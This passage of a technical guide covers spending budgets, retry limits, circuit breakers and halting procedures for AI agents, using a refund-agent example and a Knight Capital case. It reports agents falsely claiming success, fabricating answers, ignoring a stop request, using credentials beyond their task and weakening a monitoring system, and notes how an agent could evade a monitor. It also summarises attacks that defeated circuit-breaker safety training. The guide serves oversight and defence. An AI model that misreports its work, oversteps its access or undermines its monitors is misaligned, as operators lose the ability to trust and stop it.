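where *P* is the length of the first prompt and *T* is the number of tokens each step adds. If both are 2,000, an agent processes 2.55 million tokens in 50 steps and 10.1 million in 100. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total.

Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Suppose new input costs $3 per million tokens and cached input a tenth of that:

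| Steps | Tokens processed | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | $7.65 | $1.04 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $30.30 | $3.57 |

Caching cuts the cost of the longer task by 88%, but doubling the steps still more than triples the cost. These figures apply only if the cache never expires. If the agent waits a long time for an approval, the provider may charge the full price for the whole history at the next step.

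Shortening the history also saves money. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every tool result in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising old results, even with cached input priced separately. Deleting results wasn't worth the savings when the agent needed the information later. On 12 such tasks, agents completed two when old results were deleted and 10 or 11, depending on the provider, when they were summarised.

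A malicious tool can exploit the growth by returning long, plausible results that the harness resends at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack on several models, most of them now old. Of the 69 attack sessions for which they had prices, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. Nine ordinary sessions each cost $0.025 or less.

Overspending also happens without an attacker. Khan collected 63 incidents from public bug reports on agent software between 2023 and 2026. One Claude Code user lost $235 in four days because a fault made the agent compact its conversation repeatedly, and a user of another program reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Retry loops were the largest group in the wider catalogue, which also includes requests for missing budget features. Khan searched specifically for such failures, so the catalogue does not show how common they are.

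The simplest budget is a cap on steps, which guarantees that a loop ends. It limits spending poorly, since one step may cost a hundred times as much as another. It also needs adjusting for each model. On eight chip-design tasks in *GateTruth* (2026), the median Claude Opus run used 7.5 tool calls and about 25,000 tokens, while the median Claude Haiku run used 28 calls and 208,000 tokens. A step cap chosen for Opus could stop Haiku partway through ordinary work.

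AWS recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. Microsoft points out that the more common monthly cap on an account takes effect too late to stop a single runaway task. By then the task has finished, and the operator may not be able to tell which task caused the spending.

A tight task budget can stop useful work. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a limit of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows, which needed eight to 12 steps each. In another test, with one model and 24 workflows, the agent completed 13 on a fixed budget of $0.10. A second policy started at $0.10 and released more, up to $0.16, when software outside the model confirmed that the agent had reached a milestone. The agent completed 22 workflows under this policy, at an average cost of $0.113, compared with $0.099 under the fixed budget.

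Zhang and colleagues did not compare this policy with a flat budget of $0.16, so the larger allowance may explain most of the gain. The milestones do prevent an agent stuck in a loop from getting the extra $0.06. They work only for tasks where software can check progress, and the agent's own report of progress should not count.

Spending budgets are harder to enforce exactly than refund limits, because nobody knows the price of a model call until it ends. *GateTruth* checks its budgets between calls, so one long call can exceed them. Khan avoids this by reserving the highest possible cost before each call, but the default estimate averaged about six times the actual cost. The program returns the unused part after each call, so the main drawback is that it may refuse an affordable call near the end of the budget or when several agents run at once. Khan warns that the method can fail with reasoning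 models, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning beyond the caller's output limit. For those models, the operator should also set the provider's limit on reasoning.

### How retries multiply

When several layers of software retry a failed request independently, their attempts can multiply. Google's book chapter *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a web page, a front-end server and a back-end server that each make up to four attempts. If the database keeps failing, one click can send it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, gives a total of 243 for five layers with three attempts each.

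An agent adds its own layer of retries. If the model tries a refund four times, the harness tries each of those calls four times, and the payment library tries each of the harness's calls four times, the provider may receive 64 requests. If it pays every request but its replies get lost, and nobody attached an idempotency key, the customer receives $2,560 instead of $40. A rate limit on the model's calls would count only four refunds. The shop should therefore place the limit below all the retries, where it counts every request sent to the provider.

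Google and Amazon both recommend retrying at only one layer. For refunds, that layer should be the sender, because it has the saved key. Google also advises against retrying permanent errors, such as those caused by a malformed request.

The sender should also randomise its growing pauses between attempts. AWS's *Retry behavior* gives the formula used in Amazon's own client software:

delay = random number between 0 and 1 × min(20 seconds, base × 2^*k*),

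where *k* is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second, and so on. The base is one second if the service has rejected the request for exceeding a rate limit, and 0.05 seconds for most other temporary faults. After a rate-limit error, the first wait is therefore at most one second, the second at most two and the third at most four. Without the random factor, 1,000 clients that failed together would all retry together and might overload the service again.

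Longer waits do not limit the total number of retries, so Amazon's software also has a retry budget. It starts with 500 tokens and deducts 14 for a retry after an ordinary temporary fault. A first-time success adds one token back, and a successful retry returns the tokens deducted for it. If every request fails, the client can make 35 retries, after which it reports each new error immediately. Google suggests a simpler limit, such as 60 retries a minute for each process. Neither budget covers a whole fleet, so twenty agents with separate copies of Amazon's client could make 700 retries between them.

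### Harm that stays within the limits

A rate limit gives no protection when one permitted call does all the damage, as the deletion at PocketOS did. Slow harm can also stay under the limit. If the refund agent normally issues 30 refunds an hour, a limit of 60 leaves room for 30 bad ones, which would lose the shop $9,600 over an eight-hour day. A daily value limit of $12,000, a quarter above the normal $9,600 in refunds, would cut the possible loss to $2,400 a day.

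Lowering the limits further would block legitimate work when demand surges. Suppose the shop recalls a faulty product and 300 customers ask for refunds at once. With a bucket of 10 that refills at 60 an hour, the last customer waits almost five hours, even if nobody else asks for a refund. If the usual 30 requests an hour also continue, clearing the backlog takes nearly ten hours.

Someone could also use up an allowance on purpose. Zhang and colleagues note that under a spending cap, an attack meant to cost the operator money interrupts its service instead, because the agent runs out of budget before it finishes the task. Separate limits for each customer and each tool make this harder, since one source can then exhaust only its own share. For a recall, the shop can let a supervisor raise the refund limit for a few hours from an account that the agent cannot access.

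## Circuit breakers and when they should halt an agent

A circuit breaker can stop a faulty agent that a rate limit would only slow. To use one, the operator has to choose which signal the breaker measures, set a threshold and decide who may restart the agent.

### The original circuit breaker

An electrical circuit breaker cuts the current when more flows than the wiring can safely carry, and a person can switch it back on afterward. *Release It!* (Nygard, 2007) popularized a software version for programs that depend on other programs. When a remote service stops responding, each call to it waits until a time limit expires. The waiting calls use up the caller's resources, so the caller may fail too, followed by the programs that depend on it.

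*Circuit Breaker* (2014) explains the pattern with short code examples. The breaker is a wrapper around the call and has three states:

| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through, and the breaker counts failures | Too many failures open the breaker |
| Open | It returns an error at once, without reaching the service | After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open |
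| Half-open | A trial call goes through | Success closes the breaker; failure opens it again |

The simplest circuit breaker opens after five consecutive failures, and any success resets the count to zero. If a service fails half of its calls at random, it takes 62 calls on average to produce five failures in a row. Counting failures over a recent period works better for such a service. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a breaker that counts this way and also requires several consecutive successes before it moves from half-open to closed.

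In AI research, "circuit breaker" is also the name of an unrelated training method. Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train a model to redirect the internal representations that lead to harmful output, which interrupts the output. The method made their models much harder to misuse in the original tests, but later attacks were more successful. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) defeated the published models by altering their numerical inputs directly, which requires access to the model's weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, including this one, and overcame most of them more than 90% of the time. Even a perfect version of the method would probably not stop a refund agent from paying the wrong customer, because a polite refund request contains nothing the model would detect as harmful.

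### Why an agent's breaker should stay open

A circuit breaker for an AI agent protects everyone else from the agent, which is the caller. It should therefore reset differently from Nygard's breaker, which protects a caller from a failing service.

A service often recovers by itself, so a short break is enough. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Policy Fine-tuning Best Practice* (2025) recommends starting with five seconds. A runaway agent has no comparable reason to recover, since its conversation still contains whatever caused the problem. The trial call is also more dangerous with an agent, because a refund agent that is still faulty may send another customer $40, while a service that is still down only returns another error.

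The agent's breaker should therefore usually stay open until a person has found the cause. Microsoft's TokenOps works this way, refusing every call in a halted run until an operator resumes it. The small Go package in pkg.go.dev's *brakes* (2026) does too, but by default it keeps the halt only in memory, so restarting the program clears it. A shop should store the halt in a database that the agent cannot change. The half-open state is still useful if a person supervises it, for example by checking one held refund and releasing it before the rest.

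Automatic reset is still right for the original problem. If the payment provider is down, an ordinary breaker around it can pause requests and try again later. The shop needs both kinds of breaker, with separate counts, so that a person doesn't have to restart every agent after an outage.

### Trip signals

An agent's breaker can measure several things, and each would miss some faults in the refund agent:

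| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | What can set it off wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | The same refund requested again and again | Bad refunds to many different customers | Checking whether a slow job has finished |
| Error rate | Malformed requests, an expired credential | Harmful calls that succeed | An outage at the provider |
| Spending speed | A sudden burst of refunds | A slow leak, or one huge refund | A product recall |
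| Unusual actions | A tool or credential the agent normally doesn't use | Harm that looks like ordinary work | A rare but legitimate task |
| Lack of progress | An agent that wanders or goes back and forth | An agent that efficiently does the wrong thing | A hard task |
| A broken invariant | Refunds that exceed what the customer paid | Damage that no written rule describes | Out-of-date records, a badly written rule |

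**Repetition.** tianpan.co's *Agent Circuit Breakers*, an opinion piece without measurements, suggests that a breaker store the last few calls with their arguments and trip when one recurs too often, such as five times in seven steps. The breaker should standardize the arguments before comparing them, because an agent may add a space or reorder the fields. It should also compare results, since a repeated call that returns something new may be useful. An agent that alternates between two actions, each undoing the other, shows up as a short cycle in the stored calls. The Go package more crudely counts how often an agent uses one tool in a row, whatever the arguments, so it would halt an agent that was correctly issuing refunds for a recall.

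**Spending speed.** If a fault makes an agent issue a $40 refund every second, a breaker that trips at the third refund in a minute would stop it after $80. But if legitimate requests arrive independently at the usual 30 an hour, three or more will fall in the same minute about seven times in an eight-hour day. A breaker that trips at the 15th refund in ten minutes would let through $560 but raise a false alarm only about once in three months. If the fault only doubled the rate to 60 an hour, this second breaker would take about two hours to trip.

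**Unusual actions.** If an agent uses a credential from outside its task, as happened at PocketOS, that is grounds to halt it. Other anomalies are weaker evidence that something is wrong. tianpan.co suggests comparing the mix of tools used in a run with the usual mix, but using a mismatch only to alert an engineer rather than halting the agent, because some legitimate tasks need 300 file reads.

**Lack of progress.** The same article proposes that the agent regularly report its next goal and remaining steps, and that a separate program check whether these change. An agent's own account is a poor basis for this check. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested an agent on 361 desktop-computer tasks, and it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. The agent could declare failure but never did so in about 9,100 calls. Software should confirm the progress, as with the milestones that release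 extra budget.

An **invariant** is a condition that should always hold in the data, such as "refunds on an order never exceed the payment". The shop can check it without knowing how the agent behaves. A violation is much stronger evidence of a fault than an unusual pattern, so it can justify an immediate halt. A database can enforce such a rule only in its own records, but the breaker can also compare those records with the payment provider's, which would reveal a refund that the agent had issued from the command line.

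### Checks before and after a call

The harness can check a signal before a tool call, after it, or both. Before the call, the harness has access to the tool name, the arguments and the agent's earlier actions, so it can refuse a repeated refund or one that would exceed the speed threshold. Errors, actual costs and returned data are available only after the call, so a breaker tripped by one of them can stop only the next action.

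The difference matters most when a single action does the damage, as at PocketOS. If the shop uses an outbox, a breaker that trips after the agent's refund call can still prevent the payment.

*Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) gives example code that runs checks before and after each call. Before each call, the code calculates a risk score from the time, calls and text used so far, signs of malicious instructions, and the number of write actions. It allows the call if the score is below 0.60, pauses the run at 0.60 and halts it at 0.80. Any sign of sensitive data halts the run immediately.

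A breaker can easily contain a threshold that never trips, as this code does. Sensitive data can add up to 0.25 to the score, but the run always halts before that counts. The other weights total only 0.75, so the score can never reach the 0.80 threshold. Write actions also stop raising the score after the third, so 300 refunds add no more to it than three. An operator should test each threshold with a series of invented calls that ought to trip it.

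### Is a step budget enough?

tianpan.co compares a step budget to a fuse that blows after the damage. A cap of 50 steps acts only when the agent has taken 50 steps, however useless or harmful they were. If the refund agent makes four calls per refund (reading the order, updating it, paying and emailing), such a cap lets it pay 12 bad refunds, or $480, in each task. Engineers also tend to raise the cap when a hard task runs out of steps, which allows the next runaway agent to do more.

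The same article still recommends keeping the cap, which takes a few lines of code and needs no data about normal behaviour. The cap also doesn't judge whether the agent is making progress, so nothing the model writes can make it allow another step. Caps stop many runs in practice. In one part of a benchmark that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed, the harness rather than an agent ended nearly half the failed runs.

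Step counts also do fairly well as an alarm. Kumar and colleagues compared one with their own monitor, CURA, and with a count of the text the agent produced. They tuned all three to keep false alarms on successful runs below a chosen limit:

| Limit on false alarms | Failures caught by CURA | By text count | By step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

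The more complex monitor catches more failures at the two higher limits, but a step count provides much of the benefit. These were failed desktop tasks, not harmful actions, and failing agents tend to take longer. None of the three would catch a harmful action that comes early.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose 2% of the refund agent's calls normally fail, and the breaker trips if five or more fail in a window of 20. If failures are independent, the chance of a false alarm in one window is

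P(*X* ≥ 5) = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.02^*k* × 0.98^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 5 to 20,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* calls fail. The total is about 0.000039, or four false alarms in 100,000 windows. Twenty refund agents make about 20,000 calls a day between them, which fill 1,000 separate windows, so the shop can expect a false alarm about every 26 days. If a fault makes half the calls fail, the breaker trips in over 99% of windows.

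Changing the threshold by one makes a large difference:

| Failures needed in 20 calls | Time between false alarms | Chance of tripping at a 20% failure rate | At a 50% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 3 hours | 79% | Over 99% |
| 4 | Under 2 days | 59% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 26 days | 37% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 17 months | 20% | 98% |

The first row treats the 1,000 windows as spread over 24 hours. Five is reasonable for a severe fault. A moderate fault may take several windows to trip the breaker, which is acceptable if each failed call does little harm.

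Real breakers violate two assumptions in this calculation. The first is that the windows don't overlap. A breaker that looks at the latest 20 calls after every call makes 20,000 checks a day instead of 1,000. False alarms then occur about every six days instead of every 26. The increase is less than 20-fold because neighbouring windows share 19 calls.

The second assumption, independence, fails in an outage. Each refund agent makes about 20 calls in ten minutes, five of them to the payment provider. If the provider is down for those ten minutes, all 20 agents may trip their breakers, though none is at fault. *Circuit Breaker* advises against counting every kind of error and suggests different thresholds for different kinds. The shop can therefore leave the provider's outages to the ordinary breaker and count only errors that the agent causes, such as malformed or forbidden requests.

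Circuit breaker settings from conventional software don't work well for agents. Microsoft's guide describes a default that evaluates the failure rate only after at least 100 calls in 30 seconds, and advises that a service with less than one call a second has too little traffic for the pattern. One refund agent makes about one call every 30 seconds, so a breaker with that default would never trip. An agent's breaker should measure failures over a set number of calls rather than a set period, or combine the calls of several agents.

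### When every harmful call succeeds

An error-based breaker responds only to failed calls. If the refund agent paid 1,800 refunds to the wrong customers and the provider accepted every one, the error rate would be zero, below the normal 2%, and the breaker would stay closed even with a lower threshold.

Improvements to an agent can make this signal even weaker. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a monitor with several rules, one of which stopped a run at the second tool error. When the harness gave the model a full description of each tool's arguments, malformed calls largely disappeared and this rule fired on only 2.7% of runs. The full monitor then did worse than chance at identifying bad runs, partly because of its other rules.

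A second language model may be a poor judge of whether an agent has failed. An early monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) used a model to judge whether an agent had made up its answer. Of its 118 vetoes, 39 rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones. The developers replaced most of the model's judgement with code that checks whether the values in the answer appear in any tool's output. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) also found that models were poor at spotting agents' false claims of success. Simple classifiers trained on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims for the same amount of human review.

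A better circuit breaker for the refund agent measures harm directly, by tracking how fast the agent spends money and whether it violates invariants. Error counts are still useful, mainly for detecting when the agent is stuck.

### How well detectors perform

**Loops.** *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,575 runs of a stock-market agent, of which 57 contained an unproductive loop. A rule that looked only for repeated sequences of steps found 88% of the loops, but only 30% of its alarms were correct, because many productive runs also repeat steps, for example to look up several companies. Adding a test of whether the outputs were similar raised the share of correct alarms to 62% and still found 86% of the loops. That amounts to 49 loops found, eight missed and about 30 false alarms. The team tuned the thresholds on these same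 runs, so results would probably be worse in a new application.

**Unusual behaviour.** CURA watches for signs such as long outputs, unfamiliar screens and phrases like "going in circles". It converts them into a score *S* for each step and accumulates the scores:

*W*(now) = max(0, *W*(before) + *S* − 0.5).

One odd step soon fades from the total, but a series of them pushes it over the threshold. At a setting meant to keep false alarms below 10%, CURA caught 42% of the failures in the recorded runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. It caught none of the failures on media-player and document tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and confidently with the wrong result. The agent had no reason to evade the monitor. Kumar and colleagues warn that an agent that did could avoid the telltale phrases and keep its runs short.

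Detectors are particularly weak at catching omitted steps. If the refund agent skips the check for an earlier refund, the rest of its work looks normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that omitted steps barely change the shape of a run.

**Fixed checks.** *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a statistical monitor with code that recalculates an agent's stated total and confirms that it made every required call. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor detected 48% to 100% of looping cases but at most 20% of wrong-document cases. On one set, it caught 54% of all failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Recalculating the total caught 60%, and adding the check for required calls raised this to 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. A second test had no false alarms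 in 64 healthy runs, but with 127 healthy runs in all, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%.

The fixed checks suit tasks with a known answer format and known steps, and Dubey had deliberately introduced most of the failures. Still, the comparison supports using an invariant wherever the shop can write one. The statistical monitor also raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs when Dubey tuned it on one model and used it on another. A shop that changes its model would have to retune such a breaker before relying on it.

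**Language models as detectors.** *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 runs of OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, and labelled those with problems such as ignored errors or premature changes. Models without special training flagged 42% to 50% of the test runs, although only 14.8% had a problem label. A smaller model trained on the labels flagged 18.2% and found 81% of the labelled runs, so about a third of its alarms were false. Among runs that completed their task, 9.3% had a problem label, so a breaker tuned only on completed tasks would treat some bad behaviour as normal.

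Other monitors have similar trade-offs. *Learn then Bet* (2026) stopped some of a small coding model's runs early and saved 34% of the text it would have processed, with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. Zheng and colleagues cite formal monitors that caught most attacks but fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

A false-alarm rate that looks low can overwhelm an operator when faults are rare. Suppose one run in 100 is bad, and a monitor with CURA's rates watches 10,000 runs. It catches 42 of the 100 bad runs and raises about 650 false alarms, so only 6% of its alarms are correct. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, 20% of runs failed, and about 60% of the alarms were correct. Operators therefore have to estimate how often their own agent fails before they can judge whether a monitor is good enough to halt it.

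### What to do when the breaker trips

A circuit breaker can halt runs that would have succeeded. Stopping every run at a CURA alarm cut text output by 28%, but the share of tasks that the agent fully completed fell from 80.3% to 72.3%. When the harness instead handed flagged runs to a stronger model, the share rose to 84.5%.

Many designs therefore warn an agent before halting it. One TokenOps rule corrects an agent that keeps repeating the same action with the same result, and halts it if the correction fails. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing genetic data, stopped 12 of 14 loops with a message. In Microsoft's test of TokenOps as a whole, 26 of 27 runs finished within their cost cap, compared with 18 without TokenOps. The test did not measure how often TokenOps halts a run that would have succeeded.

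A warning is reasonable when the agent is only wasting steps. It is a poor first response to a bad refund, because the agent may issue another before it acts on the warning, or may ignore the warning altogether.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let the operator choose a response for each rule. A rule names an event, a condition and a response. In their notation, one for the refund agent could look like this:

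```text
rule @second_refund
trigger Refund
check order_already_refunded
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before each refund, AgentSpec runs a short function, which the shop has to write, to check whether the order already has a refund. If it does, a person decides whether to continue. The rule could instead stop the task, carry out a substitute action or make the model reconsider its plan. That last option relies on the same model that proposed the action, so it is better suited to inefficient steps than to payments.

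Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 requests for risky code. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 programs not flagged, 58 did not contain the requested fault, so the rules caught 333 of the remaining 364, or 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of those harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. The checks took under three milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run.

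In a test with a household robot agent, the rules prevented every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Both results depend on rules the researchers wrote for the kinds of risk they then tested. Rules written by OpenAI's older o1 model caught 87% of the risky code. For the robot, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring of liquids, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

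For the refund agent, the response can match the strength of the evidence. An unusual mix of tools might only alert a supervisor. A burst of refunds could pause the sender, so new refunds stay in the outbox while the agent continues to read orders and draft replies. If the alarm is false, customers wait a little longer and the agent loses no work. A refund that exceeds the customer's payment should halt both the agent and the sender, and only a supervisor should be able to restart them.

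## Making a halt take effect, with evidence from automated trading

A tripped circuit breaker only records that the agent should stop. The halt takes effect when every program that acts for the agent stops in response, and some of those programs may run outside the harness. US stock exchanges have had automatic halts since 1988, so there are decades of evidence on how halts work and fail.

### What has to stop

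After a breaker trips on the refund agent, any of the following may keep running:

- the model's loop
- queued tool calls, including approved and delayed refunds in the outbox
- scheduled jobs, such as a program the agent set up to retry failed refunds every night
- agents it started, which may run on other machines
- credentials still valid elsewhere, such as a copy in a script that pays refunds directly

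The harness can stop only the sub-agents and scheduled jobs it has a record of, so it should record each one under the task that created it. Halting the task can then halt them all. An agent with a command line can create a job that the harness does not record, so the operator should run the agent in an isolated environment and be able to shut down that whole environment at once.

### Four ways to halt an agent

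| Method | When it takes effect | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to stop | When the model reads the message, if it complies | Everything, if the model carries on; the sender and scheduled jobs in any case |
| Refuse its calls in the harness | At the next tool call | Requests already sent; actions that bypass the harness; the model's loop |
| Kill the process (the running program) | Usually within seconds | Requests already sent; the sender; scheduled jobs; agents in other processes |
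| Revoke its credentials | At once, or after an hour or more | The loop; local actions such as deleting files; anything that uses another credential |

Asking the model to stop relies on the component that may be faulty, as Summer Yue found when OpenClaw carried on after she messaged it to stop. A request is suitable when the operator has only changed plans, because an agent that is working properly can finish the current order and list what remains.

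Refusing calls is the best first step in most cases because the harness keeps running and can still record replies to requests it has already sent. The harness should also end the loop, or the shop will pay for a model that keeps proposing refunds it can't issue.

Killing the process works even when the harness is at fault, but it may lose the provider's reply to a refund request, leaving it unknown whether the refund went through. Many servers also restart a program that stops unexpectedly, so the new process has to read the halt record before it does anything else.

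Of the four, only revocation can stop a script the operator doesn't know about. If the shop suspects a credential has leaked, it should revoke it first. Otherwise it can first refuse the agent's calls, then stop the sender from taking new rows, halt the jobs and sub-agents, revoke the credentials, and kill the processes once the last replies have arrived.

### How a credential can outlive the halt

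Many services accept an access token, a temporary credential that works for any program that holds it. A second credential, the refresh token, lets a program get a new access token when the old one expires. Microsoft's access tokens last one hour by default.

Revoking the refresh token may not stop the access token from working. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), an internet standard, describes two designs. In one, the service checks the token with its issuer at every request, so a revoked token stops working almost immediately. In the other, the token contains everything the service needs to approve a request, so the service need not contact the issuer and may accept a revoked token until it expires.

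Suppose the refund agent receives a self-contained 60-minute token at 14:00, and a script on another machine copies it. The breaker trips at 14:05, and the shop halts the harness and revokes the refresh token. The copied token still works until 15:00, so if the script pays a $40 refund every ten seconds, it can pay another 330 refunds, worth $13,200. The table gives the worst case for several designs, in which the halt comes just after the agent has received a new token.

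| How the service treats a revoked token | Longest use after the halt | Extra refunds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks with the issuer at every request | Almost none | 0 or 1 | Up to $40 |
| Accepts it until it expires after 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 | $1,200 |
| Refuses it early, with a 15-minute delay | 15 minutes | 90 | $3,600 |
| Accepts it until it expires after 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 360 | $14,400 |

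*Revoking Access*, a guide for developers, gives this problem as the main reason to use very short-lived tokens. It also suggests sending services a list of revoked tokens to check. A five-minute token, however, needs renewal 12 times an hour, and refunds stop if the issuer is down for longer than five minutes. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without removing the risk.

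Microsoft's alternative is to notify its services when, for example, an administrator disables an account. The services then refuse the account's tokens before they expire, although the notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Because Microsoft no longer relies on expiry to cut off access, it lets these tokens last up to 28 hours, which makes a lost notice more serious. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that administrators can also cut off the identities that programs use, but only if the program's token carries a marker for early refusal.

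A success message from the issuer is weak evidence that it revoked the right token. Under the standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues, the issuer also reports success when it receives an invalid token, such as a mistyped one. The shop should try a harmless call with the old token and confirm that the provider refuses it.

The standard also lets a program revoke only its own tokens, so a separate halt program would need the agent's login details. *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would let an outside party revoke all of a user's tokens with one request. The February version was due to expire in August 2026, and an operator can't assume that a provider supports the proposal.

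An outbox avoids much of this trouble. If only the sender holds the payment credential, and it reads the halt record before each payment, the shop can stop refunds without waiting for any token to expire.

### Keeping the breaker out of the agent's reach

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* says OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system that monitored them. An operator should therefore keep the halt record, the thresholds, the alerts and the breaker's code where the agent's credentials can't change them. Coding agents need particular care because they may have permission to edit the repository that contains the breaker.

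The breaker can also crash without interference. If the sender pays whenever it finds no halt record, a crash removes the protection. It is safer for the sender to require a permission that the breaker renews every minute while its signals look normal. A crash then stops refunds within a minute, or after about six refunds at one every ten seconds. Every breaker outage also delays legitimate refunds, but customers already wait days for those.

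### A safe state for the refund agent

A halt in the middle of a task can do harm. If the refund agent stops after making a payment but before emailing the customer and making the final update to the order, the customer has the money but no explanation. The customer may complain again, and an employee who sees an unfinished order may pay a second refund. An agent moving a website between servers could do worse damage by stopping after shutting down the old server but before starting the new one.

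The refund agent is in a safe state when no program can send a payment or email on its behalf and every order is either untouched, complete or on a list for a person to handle. To reach that state, the sender should finish recording any request it has already sent and send no new ones. It should also pause the timers on delayed refunds, which would otherwise go out during the halt.

Stopping the agent at once may be the wrong choice for the website. The operator can instead let the agent finish the current step, or have a prepared script restart the old server. Someone has to write that script before the task begins, since nobody will have time to write it during the outage.

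The halt must not stop employees from repairing the agent's mistakes. They may need to cancel mistaken refunds at the payment provider, so they need a credential that still works when the agent's does not. They also have to take over the agent's customers. At 30 refund requests an hour, a two-hour halt would otherwise leave 60 people waiting.

### Restarting the agent

The shop can restart the agent in five steps:

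1. **Compare records.** Match the outbox against the provider's list of refunds and the email service's log. If the outbox shows 60 paid refunds and the provider lists 63, something paid three without the outbox, and the shop has to find and revoke that credential before it continues.
2. **Settle unfinished work.** Establish what happened to each request with an unknown outcome. Cancel the bad refunds still in the outbox, pay the good ones and correct the orders. After a long halt, check that the idempotency keys haven't expired before resending anything.
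3. **Find the cause.** Reproduce the fault on a copy of the system, fix it, and confirm that the same input no longer triggers it.
4. **Allow a small trial quota.** Start the agent with a new conversation and a corrected list of orders. Let it prepare 20 refunds, and have a supervisor check each one before the sender pays it.
5. **Restore the limits in stages.** For example, allow ten refunds an hour for a day before returning to 60.

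The trial can reveal a severe fault but may miss a rare one. If half the agent's refunds are still wrong, the chance that all 20 in the trial are right is about one in a million. If one in 20 is wrong, that chance rises to 36%, and the supervisor would have to check about 60 refunds to have a 95% chance of finding an error. When nobody can find the cause, the shop should keep the agent halted or give it permanently lower limits.

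Restoring revoked access can also take time. Microsoft warns that after an administrator re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to register the change, and Exchange, the email service, takes 35 to 40. When an alarm is uncertain, refusing calls in the harness is therefore less disruptive than revoking access.

### Who may reset the breaker and how to rehearse

Any employee should be able to trip the breaker, because a mistaken halt usually causes only a delay. Only a supervisor who has seen the results of the first three steps should be able to reset it, using an account the agent can't access. After a large loss, the shop can also require a second person's approval. The agent may trip the breaker but never reset it. Someone with authority to reset it has to be reachable whenever the agent runs. Otherwise, a false alarm at night will stop refunds until morning,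 and employees will be tempted to disable the breaker.

Four times a year, US exchanges test the halts that stop all stock trading after a sharp fall in prices, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and their industry advisers. Preparation for a 2019 test revealed that the main exchanges had different plans for reopening on the day after the longest halt, and they agreed on one procedure in March 2020. The study recommended that designated trading firms take part in at least one test a year and confirm that they can process the halt and restart messages and send orders afterwards.

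The shop can rehearse a halt in the payment provider's sandbox. It starts an agent built to request a refund every ten seconds, along with a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a script that holds a copy of the token. An employee trips the breaker, and the shop counts the refunds that still reach the sandbox and records when the last one arrives. It should keep counting for longer than the token's lifetime, because a script that is still running after the halt may not issue its next refund for some time. The employee then tries to reset the breaker with the agent's credential, which should fail, and works through the restart procedure.

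### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker whose software sent customers' orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a regulatory order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how that software ran out of control. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003. In 2005 it moved the code that counted completed shares, which left the old function unable to stop, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace the old function, and the new code used the same switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked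 the work.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders with the reused switch then activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending orders without counting what it had already traded.

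In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

The employees made this worse when they tried to roll back. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so incoming orders activated the old function there too. The router stayed connected to the market throughout. If they had disconnected it first, it would have sent no orders to the market, even with the same mistake.

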